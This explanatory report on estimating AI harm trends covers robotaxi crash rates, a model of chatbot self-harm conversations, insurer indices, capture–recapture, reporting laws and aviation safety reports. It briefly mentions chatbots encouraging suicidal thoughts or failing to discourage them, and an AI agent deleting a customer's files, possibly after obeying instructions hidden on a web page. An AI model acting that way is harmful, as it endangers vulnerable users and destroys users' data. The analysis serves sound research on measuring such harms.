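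At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports, 740 more than companies filed. To explain the whole improvement, the new rule would have had to remove all 740 in six and a half months. That is a lot, but most of the earlier reports were minor. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person might have told the police about only 22% of the incidents they kept. However, these vehicles carry expensive sensors on the outside, so even a light knock can cause more than $1,000 in damage.

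With the lowest mileage estimate, 131 million, the 2024 rate would have produced about 1,230 reports. If the rule removed just 210 reports, which is quite plausible, it would account for the whole improvement. Even without correcting for the rule, using 131 million miles in the researchers' own formulas lowers the probability of "mitigating" from 91% to about 35% and raises "unclassifiable" to about 54%. That mileage is deliberately pessimistic, so the crash rate probably did fall, but 91% is too high a probability to put on "mitigating".

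An analyst could avoid most of the problem by counting only crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag, which Waymo expects the new rule to leave unaffected. These crashes are rarer, so chance would affect the counts more. The missing mileage data is a longer-term problem. NHTSA declined to collect it because the order is an early-warning system for defects and is not meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

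The rising total also leaves out crashes that robotaxis may have prevented. Teoh and colleagues found that, through the end of 2024, driverless Waymo vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. If robotaxi trips replace human-driven trips, a city's total crashes can fall even as its robotaxi crashes rise.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Chatbots have no equivalent of a crash register. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the number of conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

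The incident databases were little help. Few of the AIM's matching entries remained after the researchers had cleaned out duplicates and general articles, and the AIID had only two matches for 2024. The researchers designed their own software to abstain if either year has fewer than three. They therefore built a model from other sources, in three steps:

1. They started from the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, took the 18% who live in the United States and scaled the result up to cover other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
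2. They multiplied these users by 0.15%, the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Added up over each year, this gave an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They multiplied the conversations by the share in which they expected an undesired response. They used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

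Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. The researchers again classified the trend as mitigating and concluded that chatbots were becoming safer per use even though total harm was growing.

But the model could hardly have produced anything else. Its harm figure is exposure multiplied by the rate of undesired responses, so dividing by exposure only brings that rate back:

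(exposure × undesired rate) ÷ exposure = undesired rate

For 2024, 2.4 million divided by 4 million is 60%, the figure entered at step 3. For 2025, the result is 33%, an average of the 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each part of the year. The falling harm rate is an assumption of the model and isn't based on incident data. If the AIID had recorded 1,000 such suicides in 2025 instead of a handful, the calculated rate would still have been 33%.

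The case therefore depends on how well the percentages in step 3 describe real conversations. The researchers based those percentages on their reading of test results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated graders rated the October version as behaving as desired in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to make its models fail, and it warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the warning for a related set of tests.

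Difficult tests probably make the totals of 2.4 and 4 million much too high, but they needn't distort the trend. If chatbots fail a tenth as often in ordinary conversations as in the tests, both totals shrink tenfold and harm per conversation still falls by the same percentage. Some evidence from late 2025 suggests that failures fell at similar rates in tests and in ordinary use. Between the August and October versions, the failure rate in the difficult conversations fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%, and OpenAI estimated that failures in real traffic fell by 65%.

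The larger improvement in the model comes from replacing GPT-4o, the older default, but the evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI also asked clinicians to grade answers, and they found 52% fewer undesired ones from the October model than from GPT-4o. That cut would bring the researchers' 60% down to 29% rather than 8%. Neither figure is definitive because the graders and conversations differed, but the harm rate would have fallen considerably less using the clinicians' result.

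Other assumptions affect the totals more than the rate. OpenAI published the 0.15% in October 2025, and the model applies it to every month since January 2024. OpenAI cautions that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate substantially. An "undesired" response is one that doesn't fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, which is a broader category than failing to discourage suicide. The model counts harm in conversations, so the 4 million figure is not a count of injured people.

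The model also treats every chatbot as if it behaved like ChatGPT. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion chatbots designed to agree with their users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest analyzing teenagers and character platforms separately. A fall in the average harm rate could hide a rise among teenagers or on those platforms.

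Assuming an uncertainty factor of 2 for the harm estimates, the formulas gave a probability of 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". A factor of 4 seems at least as reasonable for estimates built from deliberately difficult tests, and it changes the probabilities to about 57% for "unclassifiable" and 31% for "mitigating".

Dividing other measures of harm by the same exposure shows how much depends on the numerator:

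| Measure of harm | Growth, 2024 to 2025 | Growth per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | × 9.6 | × 3.2 |
| Matching AIID entries | × 6 | × 2 |
| Individual AIM cases after cleaning | × 3 | unchanged |
| Modelled harmful conversations | × 1.7 | × 0.56 |

Dividing the raw entries by exposure does not correct for changes in how likely incidents are to be recorded. Lawsuits and publicity probably raised that likelihood for self-harm cases in 2025. An analyst who adjusted only for exposure would conclude that chatbots had become two or three times as dangerous per conversation, when part of that increase probably came from more complete recording.

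### Cases without a usable denominator

Mengesha and colleagues deserve credit for leaving three other cases unclassified, because an analyst could easily have found numbers to divide in each.

One concerned AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. Verizon's yearly data breach reports show 927 confirmed breaches in the whole financial sector in the first period and 1,300 in the second, a rise of 40%. For firms known to be large, the figure fell from 117 to 50. The size of most of the firms was unknown, and the mix of organisations that send data to Verizon changes every year, so it was unclear even whether harm had risen or fallen. To calculate a harm rate, the researchers would also have needed the number of attempted attacks, including undetected ones.

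Another example was wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, while seven federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 searches over several years. State and local police run most searches, and nobody compiles their totals. The researchers could only estimate the share of cities using the technology, by extending a trend from data that ended in 2020. Their estimate for 2025 was 32%, with a range from 25% to 56%.

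Whether investment scams with deepfakes became more dangerous can depend on the choice of denominator. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of Americans who use the internet hardly changed, so each of them became about 50% more likely to complain of such a fraud. But attempted scams may have grown faster than complaints, in which case each attempt became less likely to succeed. The researchers thought this more likely than not, but had no usable count of attempts. They also had no earlier figure for AI-related complaints, because the FBI first gave these a separate section in its report for 2025.

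In two of these cases, someone causes the harm deliberately. A robotaxi company knows how far its cars have driven, even if it keeps the figure private, but no one can count every phishing email or fake video call.

### An insurers' index of incidents against usage

Trout and colleagues tried to adjust incident counts for generative AI as a whole by usage, much as crashes per mile adjusts car crashes for distance driven. They asked only whether incidents or usage had grown faster between 2023 and 2025. They didn't try to calculate a rate because their sources measure such different things.

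Their incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits, and two sets of figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material. Their usage index averages the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. They scaled each series to its starting value before averaging.

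By 2025 the incident index had grown by a factor of 3.8 and the usage index by a factor of 19, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two of the series. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits and had almost no data for 2023.

These repetitions show that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't detect a bias that several series share. The researchers list many biases. Companies that invest more in detection ban more accounts, and some of those bans may have prevented harm. This inflates the incident index, so the true improvement could be greater than 80%. Models that reason at length process far more text for the same task, which inflates usage and exaggerates the improvement. If the AIID is missing a growing share of incidents, as the researchers suspect,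 the ratio would have fallen even with a constant harm rate. To explain the whole decline, however, the probability of recording an incident would have had to drop to a fifth of its former level in two years.

The people behind the index have an interest in AI looking both reliable and dangerous. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the co-authors include staff of insurers, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The index appears in a plan for expanding insurance for AI agents. Evidence that AI is becoming more reliable helps show that insurers could cover it profitably, and it also benefits AI companies. But people buy insurance because they fear losses, and the plan also warns that the worst incidents seem to be getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. The index gives a refund dispute and a death the same weight.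 Apart from Trout, the co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in the plan.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on which incident and exposure series an analyst compares. Over two years, generative-AI incidents in the AIID roughly doubled while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. Only one of the researchers' comparisons takes both figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message fell by about 12%, and even that figure depends on how hard OpenAI was looking for violations.

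## Independent checks: random samples, overlapping lists and compulsory reports

To learn what share of events a tracker records, an analyst has to find some of the same events another way. Epidemiologists did this during the pandemic by testing people picked at random, including people who felt well. There are several checks for AI incidents, but none is as good as random testing.

### Testing people at random

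England had two large random-sample surveys. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran the Coronavirus Infection Survey from April 2020 to March 2023, picking households at random and swabbing the same people repeatedly. Imperial College London ran REACT-1, which sent swabs to a new random sample of patients registered with family doctors in each of 19 rounds. Most rounds tested around 100,000 people or more.

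If 1% of a random sample of the population tests positive, about 1% of the population is infected, however many people have gone to a test centre. Dividing reported cases by estimated infections gives the probability that an infection is recorded.

A sister study, REACT-2, sent finger-prick antibody tests to about 100,000 adults in June and July 2020 to estimate how many people had ever had the virus. Ward and colleagues estimated from the results that 3.36 million adults in England had been infected by mid-July. By autumn, the ONS could estimate new infections directly from its repeated swabs.

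| England | Estimated infections | Reported cases | Infections per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to mid-July 2020 | 3.36 million | about 250,000 | about 13 |
| 17–23 October 2020 | 51,900 a day | about 17,500 a day | about 3 |

The probability that an infection was recorded rose from about 7% to 34%, mainly because most people with symptoms could not get a test in the first wave. Reported cases could have risen 4.5-fold between the two periods without any rise in infections.

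In early 2022 the recording probability fell. The ONS estimated that 3.7 million people in England had the virus in the week to 6 January and 4.1 million in the week to 26 March. REACT-1 also found more infection in March (6.4%) than in January (4.4%). Reported cases dropped from roughly a million a week to half a million, so anyone who followed only those would have thought the epidemic had halved. The survey estimates include people who caught the virus in earlier weeks, so dividing them by weekly cases doesn't give infections per case. They can still be compared between the two dates if infections lasted about equally long.

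The surveys had weaknesses too. Most people invited to the later rounds of REACT-1 did not take part, and low response had badly skewed the results of the Facebook vaccination survey. Because antibodies fade, surveys that test for them can also miss past infections. REACT-2 found antibodies in 6.0% of adults in early summer 2020 and 4.4% in September, although the share of people who had ever been infected could hardly have fallen.

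Random samples are also poor at measuring rare events. If a harm affects one person in 1,000 each year, a survey of 100,000 people will find about 100 victims. If it affects one in 100,000, the survey will find about one, which is too few to show whether the harm has doubled. Many of the worst AI incidents are probably that rare.

### Asking users and AI companies

The nearest AI equivalent of a random swab is to survey people about whether AI has harmed them. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed teenagers about AI companions in April and May 2025. Mengesha and colleagues cite its findings that 52% used companions regularly and 12% used them for emotional support. In the same survey, about a third of the teenagers who had used a companion reported that it had said or done something that made them uncomfortable.

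Such a survey reaches people who would never talk to a journalist, so it avoids the disclosure and capture filters. The detection and attribution filters still apply, because respondents can report only what they noticed and connected with AI. In this survey, "uncomfortable" could mean anything from an awkward joke to encouragement of self-harm, and the responses could not include those of teenagers who had died.

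AI companies can see conversations that neither party would report. The best-known estimate from such data is OpenAI's 2025 figure for how many users show signs of suicidal intent. But a company sees only what happens in the chat, and can count only what its software detects. It also decides what to measure and whether to publish the result. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most-used chatbot.

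Mengesha and colleagues argue that surveys and company data are needed for harms too common to list one by one, such as sexual deepfakes, and for harms too private for anyone to report. To show a trend, someone would have to repeat the same survey or measurement for several years.

### Estimating what two lists miss

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They tag a catch, release it and see what share of the next catch has tags. Epidemiologists use the method for disease registers and call it capture–recapture.

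Suppose database A has 200 incidents from one year, database B has 300, and 60 incidents appear in both. B caught 60 of A's 200 incidents, or 30%. If B also caught 30% of the incidents that A missed, its 300 entries are 30% of the true number, which must be 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000. In general:

share that B caught = overlap ÷ list A

true number = list B ÷ share that B caught = (list A × list B) ÷ overlap

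With these figures, the estimated total is (200 × 300) ÷ 60 = 1,000 incidents. The databases hold 440 different incidents between them, so 560 are on neither list. The recording probability is 20% for A and 30% for B. An analyst who repeated the calculation every year could see whether those probabilities were changing, which the two counts alone can't show.

The method depends on several demanding assumptions. Both lists must cover the same kind of event in the same place and period, every entry must describe a real event, and the analyst must match entries correctly. If the analyst misses 10 of the 60 matches because the databases describe the incidents differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

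Most importantly, an incident's presence on one list must not make it more or less likely to be on the other. This condition fails if one database copies from the other. It can also fail even if the editors never communicate, because some incidents are easier for everyone to find.

### When both lists come from the news

Suppose 2,000 harmful events happen in a year. Of these, 200 are prominent, and each database has a 60% chance of recording any one of them. The other 1,800 are obscure, and the chance is 5%. Within each group, the databases record events independently.

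| Kind of event | True number | Expected on each list | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 200 | 120 | 72 |
| Obscure | 1,800 | 90 | 4.5 |
| All | 2,000 | 210 | 76.5 |

The two-list estimate is (210 × 210) ÷ 76.5 ≈ 576, less than a third of the true number. Database B caught only 10.5% of all events, but the estimate uses 36%, the share of A's events that B caught. That share is higher because A's list is full of prominent events, which B was also likely to catch.

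Estimating the two groups separately would give the right answers, 200 and 1,800. But an analyst would have to know which events were equally easy to find, and the obscure group has so few matches that chance could greatly change its estimate. Two matches instead of the expected 4.5 would give an estimate of 4,050, and eight would give about 1,010.

The method can also give the wrong trend. If harm stayed the same but newspapers began to cover obscure events twice as often, each database's chance of recording one would rise from 5% to 10%. Each list would grow from 210 to 300 events, and the expected overlap from 76.5 to 90. The raw count in each database would rise by 43%, while the estimated total would rise by 73%, to 1,000.

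Lists can also overlap too little. If one database drew only on English-language newspapers and the other only on the rest of the world's press, they would share few incidents even if both were nearly complete for their own regions. The estimate would then be far too high.

### Matching the AIID with the AIM

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched the AIID with the AIM in *Whose Risks Count?*, but their published totals don't include the overlap that the formula needs. They combined the early September 2026 versions of both databases and AIAAIC. They linked records that shared an AIID number or a news article. They also looked for similar records dated within 45 days of each other and used a language model to judge whether these described the same incident.

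The result was 9,001 incidents since January 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC together, and the other 6,129 came from the AIM after duplicates were merged. These totals therefore don't show how many of the 2,872 were also in the AIM. The team has released its data, so someone could probably count them.

The estimate would depend heavily on the size of the overlap. If the AIID and AIAAIC are treated as one list, an overlap of 2,000 would imply about 11,700 incidents in total, an overlap of 1,000 about 20,500, and an overlap of 500 about 38,000.

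Any of these totals could be badly wrong. Missed matches between records make the estimate too high. The model was instructed to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. The 45-day window could also separate records of the same event, since databases often date an incident much later than the harm. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap was 117 days.

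Shared sources make the estimate too low. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the AIM probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. A widely reported scandal will usually appear in both. Other errors make the estimate too high, but there is no reason to expect the two kinds to cancel out.

Counts on one topic are no easier to combine. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) reports 600 incidents affecting workers in the AIM and 57 in the AIID, in searches run in August 2024. The tenfold difference is partly due to the different search methods. The AIM search covered the United States since January 2023 and relied on the database's own labels, and 35% of the results were future threats. For the AIID, Ledford searched all years by keyword, read the results and excluded speculative harms.

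A match would be more useful for checking whether the recording probability has changed. For instance, if the AIM contained 30% of the AIID's incidents from 2023 and 45% of those from 2025, it would have become 1.5 times as likely to record the kind of event that the AIID lists. A 50% rise in the AIM's count of such events would then be no evidence of more harm. This assumes that the AIID's mix of incidents stays similar, because a shift towards famous cases would also raise the percentage.

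### What the new reporting laws require

Compulsory reports would make a better comparison, because companies would have to file them whether or not a newspaper was interested. Three laws are most relevant.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mainly providers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants | Developers of the most powerful models | A handful of large developers of such models |
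| What they report | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage and breaches of fundamental rights | Catastrophic harm, dangerous security breaches and loss of control | A similar range of extreme events |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start date | 2 August 2026 in the original Act | 1 January 2026 | January 2027 |
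| Publication | Not required | Individual reports stay confidential; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | No requirement to publish individual reports |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even under the original timetable, Article 73 could have produced only four months of reports by December 2026. Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models fall under Article 55, and those reports go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports.

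The thresholds exclude most of what the AIID records. Under SB 53, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A woman who paid a ransom after hearing her son's cloned voice would not appear in reports under any of these laws. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

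Experts haven't settled where the threshold for compulsory reporting should be. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists its scope as an unresolved question, along with how to support voluntary reports of incidents outside that scope. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025.

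### What compulsory reports would add

If a European authority received reports of 100 serious incidents in a year and the AIID had 20 of them, the AIID's probability of recording that kind of incident would be about 20%. If the AIID had 40 of the next year's 100, the probability would have doubled. Because the AIID is public, the authority could do the matching itself and publish only the percentage, keeping the companies' reports confidential.

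Abraham and colleagues also want governments to support independent databases, partly so that analysts can use them to verify what companies report. They recommend reporting deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, which would make delays shorter and more predictable.

Company reports could also help establish whether AI caused a harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases seldom contain an AI agent's activity logs or written reasoning, because companies contribute voluntarily and such material is sensitive. Unlike most newspaper articles, a log could show whether an agent that deleted a customer's files misunderstood the request or followed instructions that someone had hidden on a web page.

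Compulsory reports would still miss events that companies overlook or consider outside the rules. American securities law already requires listed companies to disclose material risks to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

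The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and software errors, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. Companies had to disclose risks to investors, and they mostly left out harms that cost investors nothing. If an AI law required companies to report only deaths, the resulting list would be similarly selective.

### Why a new duty makes counts jump

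In Britain, organisations sent the data-protection regulator about 3,300 reports of personal data breaches in the year from April 2017. In May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation made it compulsory to report most breaches, and the regulator received about 14,000 reports in the next eleven months. Breaches may have become more common, but they are unlikely to have quadrupled just as the law took effect. In more than 80% of the cases it closed, the regulator required no action from the organisation, which suggests that many organisations reported minor breaches to be safe.

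The same could happen to an AI database that included compulsory reports. If 1,000 serious incidents happen every year and the database normally records 5% of them, its count is 50. If a new law leads companies to publish reports on 300 incidents, the database will already have about 15 of these and will gain 285. The count rises to 335, almost seven times as many, while the amount of harm stays the same. If more companies comply in the following years, the count will keep rising.

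Reporting can surge even without a new law. Among the companies Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the share disclosing any AI harm in their filings rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Disclosures of many types of risk rose together after ChatGPT appeared. Only 6% of the first-time disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year.

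An analyst can avoid a false jump by keeping compulsory reports in a separate series and measuring growth only after companies have had time to adapt. The older count from news and volunteers should continue with the same methods. If that count stays level while compulsory reports raise the total, the increase is more likely due to the law than to more incidents.

### Two million reports from aviation

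*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), McGregor's founding paper for the AIID, credits shared accident and incident records with much of the improvement in airline safety and takes them as a model. But Richards and colleagues note that specialist teams investigate aviation accidents, whereas the AIID has to rely mainly on the press.

American aviation also has a voluntary system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which resembles the AIID more closely. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it accounts of dangerous situations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, and NASA runs it. According to NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA transferred the work to NASA because people had misgivings about reporting to their regulator.

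NASA removes names from the reports before they enter the public database. Someone who broke a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude therefore has a stronger reason to report than one who noticed a broken runway light, so the mix of reports partly reflects the FAA's enforcement policy.

By the end of 2023, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than two million reports. The *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the average as about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, a 22-fold increase. Commercial flying became much safer over the same decades, so treating the number of reports as a measure of danger would wrongly suggest that it had become more dangerous.

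Reports also fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, and had almost recovered by 2023. Airlines cancelled many flights during the pandemic, so the fall doesn't show that each flight had become safer.

The FAA warns that ASRS data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends" because many people don't know about the system, some groups have more reason to report than others, and whether people report an incident depends on how serious it seems. But it recommends using the reports to identify hazards and the warning signs of accidents. One report of a confusing taxiway can be enough to get the markings repainted, even if many other pilots never reported the problem.

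NASA considers its counts useful as minimums. doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* quotes NASA's example of 34,404 altitude overshoots reported between 1988 and 1994. At least that many happened, but the true number could be far higher. NASA does not verify reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so even the minimum depends on people telling the truth.

Fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA's analysts screen every report and choose which ones to process fully, so a change in their priorities could alter the number of entries on a topic even if pilots' reports stayed the same. AI companies might well share more through a confidential system like this one, but its yearly total would be no better as a measure of harm.

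NASA also tried to obtain the missing rates from a survey of pilots, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that a National Research Council review concluded the data should not be used to measure rates or trends in safety. The researchers sampled pilots because sampling individual flights, the ideal method, was impractical (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). Two pilots in the same cockpit could therefore report one event twice. The survey of private flying also included charter and commuter flights, so it was unclear what kind of flying any rate described.
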